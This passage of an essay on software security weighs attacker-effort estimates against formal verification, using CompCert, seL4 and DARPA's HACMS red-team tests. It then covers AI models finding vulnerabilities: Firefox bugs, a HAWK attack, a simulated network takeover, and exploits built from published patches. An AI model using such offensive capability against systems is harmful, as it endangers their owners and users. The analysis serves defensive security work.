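But the owner's loss matters too. If a breach would cost *L*, the expected loss is up to ε*L*, so when *L* is a thousand times larger, ε must be a thousand times smaller to keep the same bound. Nobody can measure a probability of one in a billion by hiring attackers, just as nobody can measure it by flying aircraft. When the potential loss is this large, it is better to limit *L*. A bank can cap the value of transfers in a day and require two people to approve anything larger, which limits how much an attacker who breaks the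 software can gain. When no such limit is possible, the effort standard cannot by itself justify running the system.

### Effort spent in vain

All these measures depend on somebody having tried to break the system, or on experts imagining an attempt. The main weakness of the effort standard is that failed attempts give a lower bound on the effort an attack requires only for the methods people tried. If a hundred experts spend a year on a product and fail, finding a flaw by their methods probably takes more than a hundred expert-years, but somebody with another method might need only an afternoon.

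More of the same effort may not reveal the problem. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) contains a pair of mathematical models that make this clear. In both, a single attempt finds a flaw chosen at random with probability 10%. In the first, every flaw has some chance of turning up on each attempt, though for many flaws the chance is tiny. In the second, 10 flaws in every 19 have a chance of 19% per attempt, and the other 9 have no chance at all. The expected share of flaws found is:

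| Attempts | Every flaw can be found | Some flaws can never be found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 52% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 53% |

The last row would settle the matter for anyone who knew how many flaws there were, but real testers don't. In the second model, they would see discoveries come quickly and then stop, just as they would if they had found every flaw. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* concludes that results from a finite budget cannot generally show whether such a ceiling exists. The hundreds of bugs that AI agents found in thoroughly fuzzed libraries suggest that such ceilings, or limits that act much like them in practice, are common.

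The best reply is that attackers, too, can only use methods that somebody has invented. The standard concerns what the attackers in a threat model can do within some period. If defenders try every method those attackers are likely to have, with a larger budget and access to the source code, and find no flaw, they have good evidence that the attackers will fail. They can strengthen this evidence by using methods that differ from one another as much as possible.

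Such evidence goes out of date, because an estimate of *C* reflects what attackers could do when it was made. Chaliasos considers a three-year-old audit "almost worthless" in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed, because methods of attack have improved so much. He sells audits and so benefits from frequent ones, but his argument is sound.

The reply works well when methods spread openly and improve slowly. A defender who has spent ten times the attacker's budget then has a margin even if the attacker's method is two or five times as efficient. The reply works badly against an intelligence agency that has kept a better method secret, and in years when a new kind of search makes some flaws a thousand times cheaper to find. No defender can get a large enough margin for those cases by repeating the old searches. To cover methods that nobody has tried, the defender needs an argument that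 does not depend on the method, such as the proof for the corrected buffer routine.

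## How formal verification raises the attacker's effort

A proof covers even attacks that nobody has tried, but only for the code and property it describes. Almost all proofs about real systems are partial in this way, so their value under the effort standard depends on what else an attacker could do.

Let *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₖ be the costs of the different ways into a system. An attacker who knows these costs picks the cheapest, so

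*C* = min(*C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₖ).

Suppose somebody wants to take control of a drone. They could send it a malformed radio message, break into its camera software and move from there to the flight controls, or bribe a technician to install malware. With invented costs:

| | Radio message | Camera software | Bribed technician | Cheapest way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original drone | $50,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 |
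| After a proof about the message-handling code | $5 million | $20,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| After also isolating the camera software | $5 million | $5 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The $5 million is the cost of finding a mistake in the trusted base. The proof alone would not raise the attacker's cost, because a sensible attacker would not have used the radio anyway. Isolating the camera without the proof would raise the cost only to $50,000. Doing both raises it 25-fold, and the technician then becomes the weak point. Like the proof alone, fixing most of the known vulnerabilities in the industrial control system described earlier barely slowed the easiest attack.

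### Ruling out a class of flaws

A proof can rule out attacks that its specification doesn't mention. *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (Chlipala, 2018) argues that proving almost any theorem about what a program does will exclude the most common vulnerabilities. For example, the developers of a program that finds the shortest route through a network might prove that it returns a shortest route, or only that it returns a list of points in the network. If a buffer overflow let an attacker run code inside the program, even the weaker theorem would be false, because the attacker could make the program return anything.

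*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* makes the same argument about a service that adds positive numbers. Suppose its developers have proved only that every answer is positive. An attacker who could run their own code on the service could make it answer zero, so the proof implies that no input lets an attacker run their own code. This rules out even code-injection techniques that nobody had invented when the developers wrote the specification.

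The argument works for attacks that give the attacker control, but a program can meet a weak specification and still leak data, so developers who care about secrecy have to specify it. For example, the machine code of the buffer routine with the wraparound flaw meets the specification "send back exactly *n* bytes" even when those bytes contain somebody's password. Chlipala mentions Spectre as another case, in which the leak is through timing.

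Within these limits, an attacker who searches the verified code for a way to take it over will not find one. Even a hundred times as many machines or a search method a thousand times as efficient would not help, unless the search found a mistake in the trusted base.

### Testing compilers with random programs

The Csmith experiments, whose result for the verified compiler CompCert came up earlier, show this effect in practice. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe the method:

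1. Csmith generates a random C program that has only one correct result.
2. Several compilers translate it, and the testers run all the translations.
3. If the results differ, the compiler in the minority is probably wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which more than 325 bugs were reported to the developers of eleven compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing.

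CompCert also failed, but in ways its proofs didn't cover. Six of the bugs were in its front end, which nobody had verified at the time. One affected a function that checks whether −1 is at most some value that can only be 0 or 1. The function should always return true, but the compiled program returned false, as it would if it had treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit in 16 bits. The next tool in the chain rejected it, so no faulty program resulted. CompCert also crashed a handful of times, which its proof allows because the theorem covers only programs that the compiler translates successfully.

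Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation passes, whereas 49 of the 79 bugs reported in GCC, a widely used compiler without such proofs, were in those passes. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to more of the front end, and Csmith found no wrong translations in the version under development in early 2011. Yang and colleagues searched for six CPU-years, or some 52,000 hours, roughly ten thousand times as long as the commercial compilers lasted.

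This ratio applies to one search method. Csmith doesn't generate programs that use text strings or fractional numbers, for instance, so the experiment provides no evidence about such programs. Someone reading the unverified code might have found a bug much sooner.

### Isolating unverified code

A drone's camera software might run on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. People keep finding new vulnerabilities in it, and proving all of it correct is not yet feasible. An engineer can still try to make a break-in useless to the attacker.

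*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains how researchers and Boeing engineers did this for a quadcopter and a helicopter, using the seL4 microkernel. They relied mainly on two theorems about seL4. One is that no component can acquire more rights than the system's access policy predicts, the same kind of guarantee that an invariant gives in a take-grant system. The other is that no component can change data unless the policy allows it.

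Each aircraft has a flight computer, which controls the motors or rotor, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground. In simplified form, the quadcopter's mission computer works like this:

1. A radio component receives messages and passes them to a cryptography component.
2. The cryptography component checks that each command comes from the ground station, and forwards only genuine commands to the flight computer. No other component can reach the flight computer or read the secret keys.
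3. The camera software and Wi-Fi run on Linux inside a virtual machine. They can send data to the cryptography component but cannot access its memory.

An attacker who has complete control of Linux can therefore send false pictures but cannot fly the aircraft. Breaking into Linux is as easy as before, but it no longer helps the attacker reach the flight controls. The developers of the cryptography component and of seL4 now have to get their work right, rather than everyone who has ever contributed to Linux.

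### The attack on the helicopter

This work was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA hired professional penetration testers, the "red team", to attack the aircraft before and after the rebuilding. They had the source code and all the design documents, and Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, adds that they took part in design meetings. The main tests were:

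| Target | Attackers' starting point | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter and helicopter | Unrestricted access to the vehicles | Six weeks | Took over both, the helicopter within an hour |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | Radio contact | Six weeks | Found no way in |
| Rebuilt quadcopter and helicopter | Radio contact, then full control of the Linux partition | Six weeks | Could disrupt the camera software but not leave the partition |
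| Rebuilt helicopter, in flight with a safety pilot aboard | Infected USB device and malicious camera software | A flight test in 2017 | Compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight |

The failures are informative because the same team had succeeded with the same kind of attack on the original aircraft. The time the team needed to take over the helicopter rose from less than one hour to more than six working weeks, or about 240 hours.

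The six-week attack on the helicopter was still small by the effort standard. A team of ten would have supplied 2,400 hours in that time, while superhuman effort begins at around ten million hours. The test results alone justify roughly even odds that the helicopter would survive another six weeks, so any confidence that it could withstand an intelligence agency for years has to come from the proofs.

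The tests are better evidence about what the proofs left out. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the argument connecting the theorems about seL4 to the security of the whole aircraft was informal. A mistake in the design or configuration could therefore have made the theorems irrelevant. Having people with the source code attack the system for six weeks is a reasonable way to look for such mistakes.

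The rules also excluded a good deal. *The HACMS program* says that the researchers assumed the hardware was correct and ruled out physical access in the early phases. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) say they could not guarantee that commands would get through if somebody jammed the radio. They also assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, so an attacker who stole that user's identity could do the same. The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without proofs like seL4's, and relied on the mission computer to keep attackers away.

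The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, called the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack". DARPA's *HACMS*, a later summary for the public, is less precise. It describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera partition, but that guarantee held only if everything in the trusted base was correct.

In August 2021, DARPA invited people at the hacker conference DEF CON to attack the quadcopter. They also failed, according to Gernot (2021), a member of the team that developed seL4. A conference contest is short, but it attracts people with different habits and tools, which matters when the main worry is a method that the previous testers didn't try.

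### Less code for people to review

Proofs also change how reviewers spend their time. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 hours of expert review. Spread over 100,000 lines of code, that is 36 seconds per line. If proofs reduce what people have to check to 2,000 lines, each line gets half an hour.

Attackers can concentrate on the same 2,000 lines, so the defender doesn't gain automatically. But defenders can review those lines before release and fix the mistakes they find, and they can choose a design that leaves little to review. Without the proofs, an attacker needs only one mistake anywhere in 100,000 lines, and no realistic budget would cover a careful review of them all.

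Chlipala notes that joining two proofs can shrink the trusted base further. A proof about software relies on a description of the processor's instructions, and such descriptions are long and often contain errors. For example, a description in which sums never wrap around would let the flawed buffer check pass. But if the chip's designers also had to prove that the chip matches that description, their proof would fail. Once both proofs succeed, the combined theorem is about the machine's input and output bytes, so the description is no longer in the trusted base and nobody has to review it for errors.

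Few systems have proofs that connect like this. Most still depend on a model of a commercial processor that its manufacturer has not proved correct.

### Sabotage

Unlike a careless programmer, whose mistakes fall at random, a saboteur can choose where to put a flaw. For example, a back door could open only when a request contains one particular 128-bit number, which random testing would almost certainly never hit. Reviewers might notice that back door, but they might miss one disguised as an honest mistake, such as replacing the buffer routine's correct check with the shorter and neater *s* + *n* ≤ 10.

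A proof has to cover every request, so a flaw with a rare trigger is no harder to catch than one with a common trigger. A proof of the neat version would fail at the requests that wrap around, whatever its author intended. People can therefore accept code from someone they don't trust. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which the author of a program supplies a safety proof and the computer checks it before running the program. The author may be a stranger or an AI system, since only the specification, the checker and the rest of the trusted base have to be sound.

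Formal verification leaves a saboteur three options. They can change the specification, which is usually much shorter than the code, so a change is easier to notice. They can write something harmful that the specification allows, such as a routine that leaks a secret through its timing. Or they can exploit a mistake in the trusted base. The AI-written patches that triggered known compiler bugs showed that this last option can take little effort.

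Other insiders attack after the software is finished. In the last phase of HACMS, the attackers played a disloyal technician who loads malware during maintenance and a supplier whose camera comes with malware preinstalled. The engineers had added a geofence, a small program that overrides the other software if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. They had proved the geofence correct, and seL4 protected it from tampering. *The HACMS program* reports that neither attack could make the helicopter leave the permitted area.

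### A component that may be perfect

Engineers have long paired a complicated system with a simple one that can override it. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, a software system of about 100,000 lines of code shuts down the reactor when something goes wrong, and a much simpler hard-wired system can shut it down independently.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to calculate the benefit. Here *A* is the complicated component, *B* is the simple one, and a demand is an occasion on which the reactor needs to shut down. The probability that *A* fails on a randomly chosen demand is *p*_A. The probability that *B* is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand, is *p*_B.

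1. The system fails only if *A* and *B* both fail on the same demand.
2. If *B* is perfect, it never fails. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that *A* fails *and* *B* is imperfect.
3. Once we know *p*_A, learning that *B* has a flaw somewhere tells us nothing about whether *A* fails on this particular demand. We can therefore multiply the two probabilities:

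P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

If *A* fails on one demand in 10,000 and *B* has a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10^−4 × 10^−3 = 10^−7. Engineers would need about 30 million demands without a failure to show this by testing alone, compared with about 30,000 to show 10^−4 for *A*.

The multiplication would be wrong for two ordinary components, because the same demands may be difficult for both. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each component fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each has a failure rate of 10^−3, so multiplying would give 10^−6. But on a hard demand both fail with probability 1/100, so the true rate at which both fail is 10^−4, a hundred times higher. The problem doesn't arise with perfection, because it is a property of *B* as a whole and doesn't vary from one demand to the next.

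A valid proof does not make *B* perfect, since the specification may be wrong. It is only evidence that *p*_B is small. Both components may also depend on the same mistaken requirement or the same faulty sensor. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *c* for the probability of such a shared fault:

P(system fails) ≤ *c* + *p*_A × *p*_B.

They suggest 10^−5 as a cautious value for *c*, in line with a limit British nuclear regulators recommend. The bound for the whole system is then 1.01 × 10^−5, about a hundred times higher than 10^−7, and nearly all of it comes from what the components share.

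An attacker who finds one demand on which *A* fails can repeat it, so *p*_A becomes 1 and the bound rises to *c* + *p*_B. The attacker will also look for whatever *A* and *B* have in common, so a value of *c* based on accidents is too low. An attacker who wants to cause a blackout may also trigger *B* deliberately to shut the reactor down.

One useful thing survives. If a system fails on one attempt in ten million, an attacker who can make a billion attempts should expect about a hundred successes. But if *B* is perfect, no number of attempts will get past it. Leaving shared faults aside, the probability that the system survives an effort *e* satisfies

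*R*(*e*) ≥ 1 − *p*_B for every *e*,

however large *e* is. Testing can't support a claim like this, because it always leaves open what would happen after more attempts.

Justifying a number for *p*_B is difficult. By the rule of three, one in a thousand would need a record of 3,000 comparable verified components, none of which turned out to have a flaw. No such record exists, and the bugs found in published specifications suggest that one in a thousand is optimistic for most verified software. It may be realistic for a component like a geofence, whose specification could fit on a page and which many people can check.

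### What to verify first

Full proofs still take a lot of work, so developers have to choose what to verify. *The HACMS program* recommends starting with components such as kernels, hypervisors (which keep virtual machines apart), compilers, sandboxes and cryptographic code, because they let people build trustworthy systems out of untrustworthy parts. A proof about the kernel, for example, limits the damage from every driver, so it protects more of the system than a proof about a single camera driver.

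Code that reads untrusted input is another good candidate for verification. Parsers turn incoming data into a form the program can use, and according to DARPA, faulty ones are behind a significant share of successful attacks. In terms of the formula for *C*, they are often the easiest way in. But the theorems can't be used to identify the easiest way into a particular system. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) recommends aiming verification at the most critical threats, and says that engineers have to judge which those are from the system and its surroundings.

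If proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, splitting a system into small modules reduces the total effort. Ten modules with 100-line specifications would take a tenth as much effort as one module with a 1,000-line specification. The design of the LionsOS operating system, described in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025), is based partly on this idea. The saving depends on being able to verify each module separately, so something like seL4 has to enforce the boundaries between them.

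Some older advice about verifying existing code is out of date. In 2017 *The HACMS program* warned against it, because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* proposed verifying several widely used programs of between 50,000 and 156,000 lines, including the database SQLite and the compression library zlib. It expected AI to speed up verification by a factor of three to ten over the next few years. Even with a tenfold speedup, verifying 100,000 lines would have taken 200 person-years. Claude's proofs about existing software, including the Linux kernel's version of zlib, have since exceeded that forecast, at least for basic properties.

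Developers should also ask whether anybody will run the verified code, since a proof about unused code doesn't make an attack any harder. Heiser and colleagues admit that seL4 is still not widely deployed more than a decade after its verification, mainly because it is so hard to build on. miTLS, a verified library for encrypting internet traffic, took ten years to develop, and its functions differ from OpenSSL's, so programmers would have to rewrite their applications to use it. Proving a modest theorem about OpenSSL itself might protect more people.

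### Attackers who go around the proof

The usual objection to partial proofs is that attackers exploit what the proofs don't cover. KRACK did this, as did most of the attacks on verified software described earlier. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) raises the objection against HACMS, which did not consider how seemingly harmless commands could make a drone fail. An attacker who can send such commands doesn't need to break seL4.

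An attacker who goes around a verified component has to work harder than before only if attacking that component used to be the easiest way in. In the table of invented figures, the proof about radio messages added nothing to the attacker's effort until somebody had also secured the camera. Someone who claims that verification has made an attack harder should therefore be able to name the easiest remaining way in and estimate how much effort it takes.

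The answer may also depend on the kind of harm. HACMS made it much harder to take control of the helicopter but no harder to jam its radio, and a jammer can be cheap. But jamming achieves less, because the designers required the aircraft to follow a preset procedure when it loses contact.

Detours tend to be harder to repeat on a large scale, so they are less attractive even when a single attack is affordable. HACMS concentrated on remote attacks because one flaw can let an attacker reach many vehicles at once. In the earlier example of home routers, a thief could recover the price of an expensive flaw by using it cheaply on a million households, each worth $20. If the only remaining way in is to visit each house, at $50 a visit, the thief loses $30 on each router.

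A more serious worry is that the word "verified" makes people careless. An owner who stops monitoring a system or installing updates because it has a proof may end up with a lower *C* than before. Comparing the red team's wording with DARPA's later summary shows how easily the conditions get lost. But owners can be overconfident without any proof. DARPA reports that Boeing's engineers believed the original helicopter was immune to cyber-attacks, but the red team broke into it within an hour.

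*Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* reports that raw theorems often do little to explain what a proof has achieved, and that verifiers need to put the result in terms the design team can use. For the helicopter, that could be "nobody can command the flight computer by radio without the ground station's key, provided the processor and the cryptography component work correctly". A buyer who reads that sentence can see that the key, the processor and the people with access to them need protecting next.

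## Whether the effort standard survives attackers who use AI

All the thresholds described so far assume that attackers have to find skilled people. Common Criteria evaluators award points for the time and expertise an attacker needs, RAND's levels count staff, and ten million hours of skilled work seemed out of reach because few organisations could assemble the specialists. AI companies now sell comparable skill, charging by the token, a small unit of text.

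The payment terminal scored 21 points because breaking it required an expert and 25 days. If an AI model let a layman do the same work in a day, the score would drop to 11 and the terminal would resist only attackers with "basic" potential, but its certificate would stay the same. Sistany (2026) points out in *After Cheap Discovery* that such certificates can cover known, unfixed flaws that evaluators judged too laborious to exploit. Evaluators revisit these flaws when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier.

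### The price of expert work

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, succeeded in three of ten attempts. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, puts the cost at $12,500 per attempt. That is about $42,000 per success, or $2,100 for each hour of human work replaced, which is more than most experts charge. But anyone with access to the model could run a thousand attempts at once, far more than they could get by hiring experts at short notice.

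The skill also spread quickly. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July four publicly released models had completed the test, the best in up to seven of ten attempts. An open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, had completed it once. Sistany notes that the institute's target networks were poorly defended and that the model faced no penalty for noisy behaviour, so a real company could be harder to attack.

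Ten million hours of work would cost $21 billion at $2,100 an hour but only $1 billion at $100 an hour, which is the budget RAND assumes for the most capable state agencies. "More than any human organisation could do" is therefore no longer a safe threshold by itself. The threshold has to be an amount of money or computing as of a stated date.

Cheaper attacks also make smaller sums worth stealing. Chaliasos cites counts showing that cryptocurrency thefts rose from 16 in January 2026 to a record 50 in August, while August's losses were about half of July's.

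### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

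The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break.

In *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) was calm about the immediate danger. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and doubling the key size could in theory repair it, though this would sacrifice the efficiency that justified the scheme. He was more concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and only extended well-known tools. The reviewers had the ingredients of the attack available but nobody had combined them, so their two years of review were weaker evidence than they seemed.

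In the same project, Mythos Preview made the best attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack remains wholly impractical. The effort needed to check a discovery has fallen much less than the effort needed to make it. The model found the faster attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### Firefox and logic bugs

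Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits 271 of them to the AI model's first search. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about two thirds of them with AI. One bug was 15 years old and another was 20. Some were in code that people had fuzzed extensively.

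Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as highly severe, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. It did not check whether each one was exploitable in practice. Because Firefox runs every website in a separate sandbox, an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over the browser. Mozilla's logs also showed the AI repeatedly trying and failing to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed, a benefit that a count of fixed bugs would not measure.

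Most of these bugs corrupt memory, which automated tools can detect. Those tools don't detect logic bugs, such as a shop's system accepting a discount code twice. In December 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of four ways to find logic bugs with language models, covering both past and unknown bugs. The simplest methods worked best. If that holds generally, an attacker mainly needs access to a good model and gains little from building elaborate tools. Defenders benefit equally, but they also have to decide whether odd behaviour is a bug.

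### The case for proof alone

Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that Mozilla's 423 fixes should terrify people. Because attackers need only one good bug while defenders need to find them all, making bugs easier for both sides to find favours the attacker. Galois, which works on formal methods, concludes that defenders have to prove whole classes of flaw impossible. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably Safe AI*, similarly argues that hostile AI systems will exploit any rules that nobody has proved robust.

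Sistany summarises Adam Chlipala's economic version of the argument. Most software has had only the accidental protection that Chaliasos described, and AI removes it everywhere at once. Chlipala argues for replacing that protection with end-to-end proofs.

This argument is strong where a proof exists, because the theorem remains true however easy it becomes to search for attacks, but it has difficulty with everything else. In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, Saxe (2026) imagines a hospital database that only doctors with US citizenship should be able to read, but whose code also admits nurse practitioners. If nobody wrote the rule down, neither a proof nor a superintelligent review of the code can reveal the mistake. Saxe adds that an AI worm could spread by persuading people to hand over their passwords, without exploiting any bug.

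Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes four security failures from one week in which the code "did what it was written to do". In one, the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO lost $292 million after somebody compromised a single outside verifier. Runtime Verification, which sells verification, argues that a specification would have forced the developers to name everything they trusted. A specification might have done that, but naming the verifier would not have protected it. Somebody would still have had to judge how much effort it would take to compromise the verifier, so even a thoroughly verified system needs the effort standard for the things its proofs assume.

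### The case for searching first

Mozilla draws the opposite conclusion from the same campaign. Its *The zero-days are numbered* says browser makers used to aim for exploits "so expensive that only actors with functionally unlimited budgets can afford them", which is the effort standard in all but name. Mozilla now thinks defenders can do better, because "the defects are finite" and AI can find them all.

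Machines could find some bugs cheaply, but only experts could find the rest. An attacker could afford months of expert labour to find one bug, while a defender could not afford that for every part of a browser. If AI can cheaply find every bug an expert can, attackers lose that advantage. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it expects this to continue because people designed Firefox in modules that people can understand. Mozilla adds that if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand, bugs may become more complex as fast as the search for them improves.

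A program that no longer changes has finitely many flaws, but the number could be 50 or 50,000. Saxe repeats the security researcher Halvar Flake's comparison of bug-hunting to fishing in a murky lake, where an angler who stops catching fish may have the wrong rod.

The public figures do not show that Firefox is running out of vulnerabilities to find. After the 423 fixes in April, Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reported 76 vulnerabilities at the end of September. A month later, TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) counted 167 fixes in a single release. Its headline attributes all 167 to OpenAI's tools, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) attributes 81 to OpenAI's model. On either count, a newer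 model was still finding many bugs after the April campaign.

These counts are poor evidence of a trend in either direction. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now releases faster and publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds internally, instead of grouping them as before. New code and better models also add to the totals. A useful measurement would be the number of new bugs found per additional million tokens when the same model is run again on unchanged code. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not "bottomed on all the latent bugs", though it was pleased with the trajectory.

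*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares a fuzzer with an AI system that also examines new code in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the AI found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37. The bug reports suggest a 25% overlap between what the two find, while separate experiments suggest about 60%.

Ecologists estimate an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times. If two independent searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, and *b* of them are the same, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*b*. Suppose the overlap is the share of all distinct flaws that both tools found:

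- At 25%, there were about 66 distinct flaws, of which both tools found 16. The estimated total is 102, so 36 remain.
- At 60%, there were about 51, of which both found 31. The estimated total is 54, so only 3 remain.

The estimate is too low if the same flaws tend to be easy for both tools to find, and it leaves out flaws that neither can find. Still, it makes Mozilla's claim testable and shows why the question is still open for V8.

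### The case for counting tokens

A third position keeps the effort standard but measures effort in tokens. Breunig argues that if models keep finding exploits for as long as somebody pays, a defender must spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will. The market value of an exploit determines how much attackers will spend. He compares this with proof of work, the system in which Bitcoin miners compete by computing. He concludes that companies should share open-source components instead of having AI rewrite them privately, since many users can share the cost of searching one library for flaws. He concedes that a popular library is also a more valuable target.

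He based this on the institute's finding that models were still making progress at 100 million tokens per attempt. antirez, who created the Redis database, objects that more attempts can't substitute for a better model, because repeated runs eventually exhaust the ideas a model can produce. His example is a bug in the OpenBSD operating system caused by several mistakes in combination. A weak model might flag one of the mistakes, but in his tests it never identified how they fit together, and he argues that unlimited tokens would not help.

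Firefox's security fixes offer some support for antirez's view. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 fixes in one release, and Mythos Preview led to 271 two releases later. Mozilla had also improved its tools and widened the search, so the change of model explains only part of the increase. Still, a security claim such as "we spent a million dollars on tokens" is incomplete without the model's name and the date.

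*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows how to include computing in the standard, and why the total amount of computing used can mislead. It counts search attempts, and the expected share of flaws found follows the same kind of formula as in the earlier model of fuzzing. Using the flaws' average difficulty in that formula overstates the share. Suppose half the flaws have a 19% chance of being found in each attempt and half have a 1% chance, for an average of 10%. Ten attempts would find 65% of the flaws on average if every flaw had a 10% chance, but they find only 49% with this mix.

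Findings also need checking. In one of the paper's examples, 1% of a model's reports are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct reports and 1% of the wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted reports are false. Recent models do far better. According to CyberScoop, reviewers confirmed over 90% of the 1,752 serious findings from Mythos that they examined, but these were only a fraction of the 23,019 potential flaws it had flagged in more than 1,000 open-source projects.

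### How much more a defender has to spend

Breunig's rule can be tested on a program that no longer changes. The defender makes *n* search attempts and fixes every flaw found. An attacker then makes *m* attempts with the same model. These are equivalent to *m* more attempts by the defender, so on average the attacker finds as many flaws as the defender would have found by continuing.

In Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments, each doubling of the search found roughly the same number of extra flaws. If AI search behaves in the same way and each doubling finds *d* more, the attacker can expect to find

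*d* × log₂(1 + *m*/*n*)

flaws that the defender missed:

| Defender's budget relative to the attacker's | One flaw per doubling | Twenty flaws per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.0 | 20 |
| 10 times | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 0.014 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 times | 0.0014 | 0.03 |

Spending slightly more than the attacker is therefore far too little. In a program with many flaws left, even a defender who spends ten times as much should expect the attacker to find two or three of them. But the required ratio is finite, and a large company can outspend a small gang a thousandfold. As before, the attacker's budget should be the total for all attackers.

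The formula fails if the attacker has a better model, because that model can find flaws that the defender's attempts would never have reached, so early access matters. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to makers of critical software first, and an open-weight model barely matched it on the institute's network test about three months later. A defender who wastes those months loses most of the benefit of early access.

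### New code and slow updates

Real programs change, and users install fixes late. Suppose that new code brings ten findable flaws a month. The defender needs a month on average to find each one, and the attacker searches a tenth as fast. The defender publishes a fix at once, but users take a month to install it. If δ and α are the rates at which the defender and the attacker find a given flaw, *L* is the delay before users install the fix, and β is the attacker's rate during that delay, the share of flaws that the attacker can use is

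1 − (δ / (δ + α)) × e^(−β*L*).

The fraction is the chance that the defender finds the flaw first, and the exponential is the chance that the attacker still hasn't found it when users install the fix. In the middle column below, the attacker learns nothing from the published fix, so β = α. In the right-hand column, the attacker can study the fix and needs two weeks on average to work out how to exploit the flaw.

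| | Usable flaws a month, if fixes reveal nothing | If fixes reveal the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Defender searches ten times as fast | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Users update within a week | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Both | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Defender finds 90% of flaws before release | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Once attackers can learn from fixes, searching faster after release achieves almost nothing, because attackers can use each fix to find the flaw and try to exploit it before users update. Searching before release helps in both columns, because the flaws it finds are removed before users get the software.

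The right-hand column is becoming the realistic one. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has found signs that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, can turn a published Firefox patch into an attack on older versions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote 948 working exploits, according to EconoTimes. Mozilla keeps the details of fixed bugs private until most users have updated, but an open-source project cannot hide the corrected code.

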